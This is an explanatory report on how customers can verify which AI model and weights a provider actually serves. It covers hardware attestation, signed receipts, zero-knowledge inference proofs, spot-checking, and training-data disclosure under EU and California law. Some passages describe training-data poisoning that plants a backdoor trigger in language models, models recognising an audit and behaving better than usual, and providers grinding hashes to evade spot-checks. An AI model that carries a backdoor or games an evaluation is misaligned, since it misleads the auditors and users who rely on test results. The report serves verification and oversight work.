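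Cohere, which is smaller than the four companies Ansari studied, already attests models it hosts. Each response from its encrypted service includes a certificate covering the processor, the GPU and the software. Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, the operating system's core and the program that runs the model, but does not name the weights. A customer who wants proof of which model ran, and not just of a private connection, should ask whether the measurements cover the weights.

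Customers also need to check which machine a report describes. On its *OpenAI* (2026) page, Phala sells access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a receipt and a "gateway report". A gateway forwards requests to the model, so a report about the gateway's software can't by itself show which weights produced the answer.

### Attestable audits

A published hash doesn't show how well or how safely a model behaves. An auditor could test the model, but the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions because the developer could train the model on them.

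*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by having both sides send their secrets to a TEE. The TEE first proves which software it is running and supplies an encryption key. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the weights, questions and code to the overall score. The statement goes into a public log.

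Later, the provider loads the model into another TEE, which runs it only if the hash matches the audited one. The charity could then receive an answer with a signed record of the model that produced it and that model's audit score, without anyone outside the audit having seen the weights.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's TEEs, which had no GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. Per 100,000 tokens, it cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The often-quoted overhead of 21.7 times is the ratio of the last two costs, while the ratio between the TEE and the GPU is about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times, and later measurements on H100s and B200s suggest it could be far smaller.

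The method also lets a developer audit a quantized model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the first came from the second. The record doesn't show that the two models behave alike. On the MMLU exam, the 4-bit model in the TEE scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model on the GPU scored 58.9%, though they also ran with different context lengths. Auditing the full model on a GPU that can hold it avoids this problem. No TEE can fix a poor test. If the questions miss a danger, or the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual, the TEE will still sign the misleading score.

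### Signed receipts

A provider can sign its answers without any special chip. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed field to ordinary API responses. The signature covers a hash of the request and a hash of the answer, so a customer can tell if a middleman has changed either one.

Most chat services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so AEX links the pieces in a chain. It computes c₀ from the request, and then for each piece

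cᵢ = SHA-256(cᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ)

where Hᵢ is a hash of the piece and its position. Removing, changing or reordering any piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. A legitimate middleman, such as a company filter that removes personal data, can add its own signed record of what it received and what it passed on.

AEX calls its signed field an "attestation", but it doesn't measure any software. Like any provider's signature, it shows only what the provider said. Guan states explicitly that it does not prove which weights produced the answer or rule out a hidden prompt.

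Receipts would still help a lot against dishonest resellers. If OpenAI signed every GPT-5 answer, a shadow API could not put OpenAI's signature on text from another model. The reseller's customers would need to trust only OpenAI, and OpenAI wouldn't need to buy new chips. AEX is still only a prototype, but some providers already sign parts of their output. According to Ansari, Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its API can recognize them when a customer sends them back.

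### What attestation leaves to trust

With hardware attestation, customers no longer have to take the provider's word for which model ran, but they have to trust the chip maker. Anyone who obtains the maker's signing keys can produce reports for machines that don't exist. A flaw in the chip's firmware can have a similar effect, though reports usually include the firmware version, so customers can refuse chips with known flaws. Whom customers have to trust also depends on whose key signs the report. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* says that on some of Google's AMD machines, AMD's technology only encrypts the memory and a virtual security chip signs the report, so customers depend on Google's platform as well as on AMD.

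Attestation can show that a server runs the approved software, but that software may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation doesn't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors in the code. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's PCC that earned the researcher who found it $150,000. The compiler bug that made Claude drop its most likely words in 2025 would also have passed attestation if Anthropic had published the measurements of the faulty version.

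The report also doesn't cover anything that happens outside the TEE. If the provider adds hidden instructions to a request before it reaches the TEE, the right model will run, but on an altered request. Encrypting the request on the customer's own computer prevents this, but it also stops the provider from filtering requests for misuse unless the filter runs inside the TEE.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. In 2025, academic researchers attached inexpensive devices to servers' memory and extracted secrets from TEEs, including keys used to sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. That position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data center and worries about hackers, but it is less reassuring if the customer suspects the provider of swapping models, because a provider that owns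 its servers can open them. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when the provider rents its machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it puts the secret weights at greater risk, since an attacker needs to break only one TEE to steal them. A customer who doesn't want to rely on any chip maker needs a proof based on mathematics alone, and for large models such proofs still take far more computation than running the audit in a TEE.

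## Cryptographic proofs and repeated computation

A verifier who holds the reference weights can check an answer by running the computation again. This requires no special chip and checks the specific answer a customer received, whereas the statistical tests compare frequencies over many answers. Comparing the results is difficult because two computers rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even when both run the same model correctly.

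### Repeating the computation

Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds up to 1,001.

A language model sums thousands of numbers to get each of its internal values. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the order of addition can change even with the number of other requests the chip is handling. Because the order can slightly affect the result, this is one source of the noise that kept Cai and colleagues from reproducing an API's answers with their own copies of the same models.

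*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates this noise. The provider sends a fingerprint of its activations, the internal values the model computed while writing the answer. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the reference weights in one pass and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating a second answer word by word, which could also diverge from the first after one changed word. The verifier accepts small differences, since adding numbers in a different order changes the activations only slightly. Larger differences suggest another model, another prompt or lower precision. TOPLOC records only the largest activations, so a fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

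The paper DiFR (2025) includes a similar check. It compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix, which keeps similar activations similar. Using just two output tokens, it distinguished 4-bit models from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A provider could cheat by writing the answer with a cheaper model and then running the right model over it once to produce the fingerprint. The activations would match. To catch this, the verifier can also repeat the random draw behind each word, using the same seed (the number that starts the random sequence). If the right model with that seed would have picked different words, the verifier has reason to suspect cheating.

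These methods don't help the housing charity, because it buys answers from a closed model. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the verifier needs the weights, the full text the model read (including anything the provider added) and the sampling seed, and that a closed model's customer has none of them. The people who can use these methods are customers of open models, auditors with access to the weights, and developers checking up on companies that resell their models.

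### Checking for less than the cost of repeating

Even customers of open models often can't afford to rerun them. But checking the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, can take far less computation than calculating it. In a small example, matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and matrix B has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Their true product has rows (5, 8) and (10, 14), but a server returns (5, 8) and (10, 15).

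The verifier picks two random numbers, say 4 and 7, and adds 4 times the top row to 7 times the bottom row. Doing this to the server's answer gives (90, 137). The same sum for A gives (15, 25), and multiplying that by B gives (90, 130). The second numbers differ, so the server's answer is wrong. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million.

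The check saves no work when a matrix multiplies a single column of numbers, which is what happens when a model writes one word at a time. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by preparing an encoded copy of the weights in advance. The server does the multiplications, and the customer's computer checks them and does everything else. This let an ordinary laptop use Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model it couldn't run on its own, at 7 to 15 tokens per second with every multiplication checked.

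Maverick still depends on public weights. To check a closed model, the customer needs a way to ask random questions about numbers the provider keeps secret.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. For a model's answer, it works roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
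2. It writes the computation as equations between whole numbers. Multiplications turn into equations directly. Functions that are awkward to write that way go into a table of allowed inputs and outputs, and the provider shows that every pair it used is in the table.
3. It runs the model, commits to all the intermediate values, and builds a proof that they satisfy the equations with the committed weights.
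4. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment, the question and the answer.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) produces a separate proof of each layer's computation and uses a chain of hashes to tie the output of one layer to the input of the next. Several machines can then work on the proofs at once, but the customer has to check every layer to get the full guarantee.

Most of step 3 consists of proving that long sums are correct. The standard tool for this is the sumcheck protocol. Say the provider has committed to the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It labels them with pairs of zeros and ones, and finds a formula that gives each number at its label:

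f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy

so that f(0,0) = 2, f(0,1) = 3, f(1,0) = 5 and f(1,1) = 7.

The provider adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 together and sends the result, 5 + 7x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 12, and sees that they add up to 17. It then picks a random value, say x = 10, where the expression equals 75. To justify 75, the provider sends f(10, y) = 32 + 11y, which gives 32 and 43 at y = 0 and y = 1, and these add up to 75. The verifier picks y = 4 and gets 76. The provider then uses the commitment to show that f(10, 4) is 76, without revealing the four numbers.

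If the provider had claimed 18, it would have had to send a different expression at the start. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly has a different value from the true one at the verifier's random x. The provider would then have to justify a new false number in each round, and the last one would not match the commitment. Real proofs use numbers from a range so large that the provider has practically no chance of a lucky guess. They also use curves instead of lines, because each term is a product, and add random masking so that the messages reveal nothing useful.

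Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion terms take only about 30 rounds. The verifier does little computation, but the provider does a lot because it has to commit to every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that these values take up far more space than the model itself. The proofs' arithmetic is also a poor fit for AI chips, which are built for low-precision numbers.

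### From minutes to seconds

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues report that this took 803 seconds on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. Three systems from 2026 show how much has changed since, although they prove different things.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One pass over a text |
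| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One H100 | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | By default, the single likeliest next token after a text |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Every token of the answer, the random draws and the stopping point |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D | 450 seconds | That less than a set share of the work was wrong |

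The systems that prove the whole computation can be compared by their proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 803 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, which is about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. Sable takes about 0.7 picoseconds. FlashProve takes about 0.56, counting only the 16.15 billion parameters that its mixture-of-experts model uses for any one token.

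The time for a 1,000-token answer follows from

time = picoseconds × parameters × tokens

At zkLLM's rate, a 32-billion-parameter model would need 30 × 10⁻¹² × 32 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 960 seconds, or 16 minutes, for 1,000 tokens. At Sable's rate, it would need about 22 seconds. FlashProve would process 1,000 tokens of its larger model in about 9 seconds. The text before the answer also counts, so a chatbot that first reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and housing law would need four times as long for a 1,000-token answer.

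FlashProve reaches 111 tokens per second by proving 24 requests in a batch. For a single request with a 1,024-token prompt, Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds to prove one new token.

#### FlashProve

Anthropic's researchers built FlashProve with cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists several uses for such proofs, from consumer products to internal security, and suggests they could help governments verify limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's open model, but the proof hides the weights, so the same method could in principle work for a closed model.

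*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each request produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can check in about 20 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

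FlashProve proves less than a customer might expect. By default, a proof covers one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer but accepts some that weren't the model's first choice. Solberg, who built the rival system, adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that an answer someone has cut short still passes. For example, an answer cut off after "You must give three months' notice unless" would pass.

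FlashProve uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast verifier on every test proof. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and no computer-checked proof covers the program that generates the protocol's proofs.

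#### Sable

Sable proves more about each answer. Its proof covers every generated token, the point where the model stopped, and the random draws, which follow from a seed that the provider can't choose alone. Solberg puts the cost of the proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, and its computing time at 41 to 50 times that of the request itself.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 would reveal all of a closed model's weights. The proofs are also large, at 135 mebibytes for a 4,096-token request. Sable therefore suits auditors of open models. A closed model's provider could use it only after adding a layer that hides the weights, and Solberg hasn't finished that layer.

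### Spot-checking

At 72 times the normal cost, no provider will prove every answer. A customer could instead demand proofs of a few answers, chosen at random after the provider has sent them all. If a fraction s of the answers is bad, k random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Proving a small random sample of answers is probably the most realistic way to use full proofs on a large service. Proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 7% to the provider's computing bill. A provider that secretly substitutes another model in 10% of its answers has a 90% chance of passing one check, but only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of passing fifty. Outside tests needed thousands of one-word answers to catch substitution at that rate.

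The same formula applies to the computation behind a single answer. FlashProve-Next, by Liang Song, an independent researcher, commits to a record of the whole computation but proves only a random sample of its steps. If half the work is bad, seven checks catch it more than 99% of the time, but FlashProve-Next uses 105 checks in each of three pools of work.

The provider selects the sample of steps to check by hashing its own commitment, so that anybody can check the proof later without contacting the provider. A cheating provider can change a meaningless random string in the commitment, which changes the hash and therefore the sample, and repeat this until the checks miss the bad steps. With seven checks, about 128 tries would be enough.

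Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, or about 18 billion billion. With 105 checks and half the work bad, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Over all the attempts, the chance of success is at most

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in two trillion, just inside the target of 2⁻⁴⁰. Catching smaller amounts of cheating with the same confidence takes more checks:

| Share of bad work to catch (s) | Checks per pool | Checks in all three pools | Proving cost |
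|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

For small s, the number of checks is roughly 73 divided by s, so catching bad work that makes up 1% of a pool would take more than 7,000 checks for that pool. If the randomness comes from outside, the provider has fewer chances to retry. FlashProve-Next has a mode that uses outside randomness and needs 153 checks in all, with a weaker target of about one in a million.

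#### What the threshold lets through

FlashProve-Next is not guaranteed to detect cheating below its threshold. Song writes that at the default threshold of 0.5, a provider could skip almost half of the work, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every answer and still be accepted.

By the formula, this overstates the risk from a provider that skips 49% of the work, because a single bad step among the 105 sampled is enough to fail. But a provider that skips 10% would pass about one time in 64,000, so it could find a sample that passes by trying about that many random strings. The danger is therefore that a provider will skip a small share of the work, such as a tenth, which is safer for it than skipping half.

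Song chose the threshold to catch providers cutting costs. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the work bad, so the proof would catch it. Somebody who breaks into a server and adds one line of harmful code to a long answer changes very few tokens, and Song says FlashProve-Next isn't meant to catch this. Sable would catch it because its proof covers every token.

A provider can also save work by ignoring the parts of a long text that matter least to the next word. The effect on the result can be as small as ordinary rounding, so a check that allows for rounding must allow for this too. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song found that a provider could save at most 34% to 55% of the computing this way. Recording one more value per step reduced the maximum saving to 19% to 37%.

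Spot-checking isn't yet faster in practice, either. FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 153 checks. Sable proved all the work of a model about fifty times larger in about a fifth of the time, on a similar chip. FlashProve-Next has the harder task, because it follows the provider's real rounding and is designed to keep the weights secret, but Song hasn't yet proved that the version that took 450 seconds hides them.

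### Cheaper checks

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) give up more certainty for much more speed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026. The server commits to all its activations in a Merkle tree, so that it can reveal a few values later and show that it hasn't changed them. The verifier starts from a random value in the model's output and asks for all the values in the previous layer that fed into it. With the true weights w, it checks that

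aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where aⱼ is the chosen value, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, and φ is a fixed function that the model applies at each step. The verifier then picks one of the aᵢ at random and does the same again, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Following a path works better than testing scattered values. In comparisons between different models, the discrepancies appeared mostly in the late layers, so a test of a random early value would usually pass. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the customer's question, which the server can't alter.

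Committing to the values and revealing a few takes milliseconds, whereas full proofs took minutes. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the test always detected a model that behaved very differently from the right one, and it withstood several attempts to forge the values. This evidence is only experimental, so a cleverer forgery might succeed. The method is poor at detecting a close substitute, such as a lightly quantized version. It also reveals some of the model's weights and activations to the verifier, so a closed model's provider would have to add a way to hide them.

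Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, a referee asks for their values halfway through the computation and learns which half contains the first disagreement. Repeating this narrows a million steps to one in about 20 rounds, and the referee then computes that step itself. A closed model usually has only one provider, though, so nobody else can run the second server.

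#### Fine-tuning under contract

Suppose the housing charity pays a provider to fine-tune a closed model on 5,000 of its past advice letters. The charity never receives the new weights. The provider could train on half the letters, or skip the training and serve the original model.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a method that requires the provider to keep records of the training. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. At the edges of each block, the provider saves the model's state and sends the charity a hash of it. Later, the charity picks some blocks at random. A TEE on the provider's side loads those blocks, checks the saved states against the hashes, repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree, within a tolerance for rounding. The weights never leave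 the provider. The same method can check answers from the finished model.

The charity keeps its choice of sample secret until the audit, so the provider can't retry until it gets an easy one. If 10% of the blocks are bad, 30 checks, far fewer than FlashProve-Next needs, find at least one about 96% of the time. But if the provider tampers with one block in 10,000, perhaps to insert a hidden weakness, 30 checks find it only 0.3% of the time.

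With AFTUNE, the charity must still trust a chip maker, but the chip has less to do, because the TEE only has to hold one block at a time while the training runs at nearly full speed on ordinary hardware. The developer must also publish a commitment to the original model, or the charity won't know what the fine-tuning started from.

### The integer model and the model customers get

Most full proofs cover a version of the model that works in whole numbers, because their equations require exact arithmetic. Commercial providers normally serve a floating-point version, which is a different model even if one is derived from the other. The floating-point version keeps a limited number of digits and rounds them in an order that varies.

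According to Solberg, FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit original differed on the most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token of a 100-token answer had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the two models would agree throughout on only about one answer in 1,100. This is a rough guide because real disagreements come in clusters, but a provider that serves one version and proves the other will often find that the proof doesn't match the answer. FlashProve's looser setting for whole answers tolerates some of these differences, but it also accepts some words that the model wouldn't have chosen.

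Song also objects that an honest provider's ability to produce a proof then depends on the model's hidden values, so each failure leaks a little information about them. After enough failures, the proofs no longer keep those values secret.

Sable proposes that the provider serve the whole-number model itself, and Solberg wrote software that does this. Serving one customer at a time, the software matched the speed of a standard 8-bit version. Serving 32 at once, it generated text at 79% of that version's rate and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

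The whole-number model is also somewhat worse. On Qwen2.5-32B, its most likely token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. An ordinary 8-bit version raised perplexity by only 0.7%. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within two points of the originals on a broad exam and a set of math problems. A provider competing on quality would be reluctant to accept even a loss that small. Its published test scores would also need to come from the whole-number model to be meaningful.

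FlashProve-Next doesn't change the served model. It checks each sampled step separately, starting from the provider's own recorded inputs, so that rounding differences can't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on five models, it rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication. However, its tolerance for rounding differences lets a provider skip unimportant parts of a long text.

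### A correct computation from a bad model

A full proof shows that a specific set of weights produced a given answer from given inputs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which reports a discussion among researchers, this would let users check whether they are getting the model that outside evaluators tested or a modified one to which the results no longer apply. It would also help a developer detect tampering by its own staff with a model in use.

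The proof gives no more assurance that an answer is correct than the evaluation did, so the tenant's "two months" can still be wrong. The provider's commitment to its hidden instructions stops it from changing them unnoticed, but doesn't let the charity read them. An instruction to favor landlords could therefore stay in place for years, with a valid proof attached to every answer.

Wang explicitly does not cover how to verify training or attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data. If someone added a false rule about notice periods to that data, the model would repeat it to tenants, and every proof would still pass.

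## Closed training data: disclosure, tests and proofs

Even a valid proof of inference doesn't show what text the developer trained the model on, and most developers of closed models keep that secret. Outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose, on tests of the finished model, or on training records that someone they trust can check.

### What secret training data can hide

A model trained on an exam's questions can score well by recalling the answers. Researchers call this contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured it on GSM8K, a popular public set of school math problems. The researchers wrote roughly 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty and gave both sets to many models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading closed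 models showed little or no drop. Models that could better predict the wording of the old problems tended to lose more points, which suggests that they had memorized some of those problems.

Searching the training data for exam questions would find exact copies but miss paraphrases. In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded questions from the MMLU exam. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the same as GPT-4's.

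Owners of copyrighted or private text usually can't find out whether a developer used it. The publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred questions about both training and the chatbot's answers to the EU's Court of Justice. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice to treat the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He did presume that the chatbot had used the articles to answer questions. A publisher in this position would struggle to support a claim about training because Google holds the evidence.

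Secret training data can also have gaps and biases. If a model learned from a lot of English housing law and very little Scottish law, it may give a tenant in Glasgow the English notice period. The housing charity could see this gap in a breakdown of the data. Without one, it will discover the gap only if it thinks to test Scottish questions.

Finally, somebody may have planted text in the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much planted text an attack needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a few poisoned documents, which began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random words. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in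 models of every size, so that they wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the attack didn't require more poisoned documents, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of that model's training data.

Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to cause subtler behavior or to affect much larger models. But almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because they probably don't contain the trigger, and outsiders can't search secret data for suspicious documents.

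### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they reveal about one leading model each, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover what went into the model (34), the model itself (30) and its use (36). Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, and companies could respond before the scores became final.

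The last two columns give each company's 2025 score on the indicators about training data.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | How it acquired data | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 8% | 0% |
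| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. That drop exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers also changed the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and 9 stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

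Wan and colleagues don't calculate how much of the fall comes from the new indicators, but their scores give a partial answer. The nine companies scored in both years fell six points on average, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The other 11 points of the fall come from a change in which companies the Index scored. Four newcomers averaged 21.5, and the five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63.

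The six-point fall reflects both stricter indicators and less disclosure by companies. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. The share of companies that submitted a report when asked also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which is still the latest edition.

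Eight of the 13 companies got no points for describing what their training data contain. Twelve published test scores for their models, but none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much the overlap inflated the scores. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), only IBM described its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and only IBM let outside parties such as auditors see it.

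Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee openness about data, as the scores of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba show. The Index gives a company the point for a sufficiently specific disclosure, without testing whether it is true.

### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

Two laws now require some disclosure about training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data used to train them, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary should contain. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022.

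| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Existing datasets | Names and links for large public ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Web pages the developer scraped | Names of crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) | No separate item |
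| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used its users' data, and from which services | Whether the data include personal information |
| Copyright | How the developer respects owners' opt-outs | Whether the data include copyrighted material |
| Data written by AI | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
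| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None set out in the law itself |

The EU's middle range for training text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amounts used for two models in that range could differ ten-thousandfold. The Commission chose not to require lists of individual works. It reasoned that the law requires only a summary and also protects trade secrets.

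Suppose the housing charity wants to know whether a developer trained on its online advice guides. If the developer's crawler took text from ten million domains, the list must name the million that supplied the most text, and a small charity's site may not be among them. The Commission recommends that developers answer owners who ask about an unlisted site, but doesn't require them to. If the developer got the guides from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, it only has to name the archive.

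Developers were slow to publish even these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, and within days the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80, plus another 46 models that the lab thinks need one.

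The summaries reveal little. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most named Common Crawl without giving the dated version they used, so readers can't look up which pages it contained. Some wrote that they "may use" a method to filter illegal content, without saying whether they did. In December, the lab graded the summaries for transparency and usefulness, giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra C+ and D+, Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C, and Claude Fable 5 C and D+. These grades depend on the lab's method, but the missing domain lists are clearly a gap. One summary from the French developer Pleias earned A+ for both, so the template does allow a useful summary.

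Even IBM and Writer, which lead the Transparency Index, have models on the lab's missing list. One is Writer's Palmyra X5, whose answers Parikh found to be closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The template requires developers to name any general-purpose model they modified, so a summary could help explain the resemblance. But Writer may not have to publish one yet. Developers have until August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and Palmyra X5 was already Writer's leading model in May 2025. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might extend this grace period by presenting new versions as updates to old models.

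Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's first demands also covered copyright. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the office was still investigating whether developers had complied with the summary rule. The office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether a particular work was in the data, so it is unlikely to answer the charity's question.

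xAI sued at the end of December 2025 to stop California's AB 2013, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it would have to reveal any particular secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted documents under the law that describe their data only in general terms. If a developer keeps its summary vague enough to protect every secret, the summary may not help anyone whose work the developer used.

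### Testing whether a text was in the data

Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the text's tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each one based on those before it. A low loss means the model predicted the text well. The test flags a text as training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold. The test's false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that it flags.

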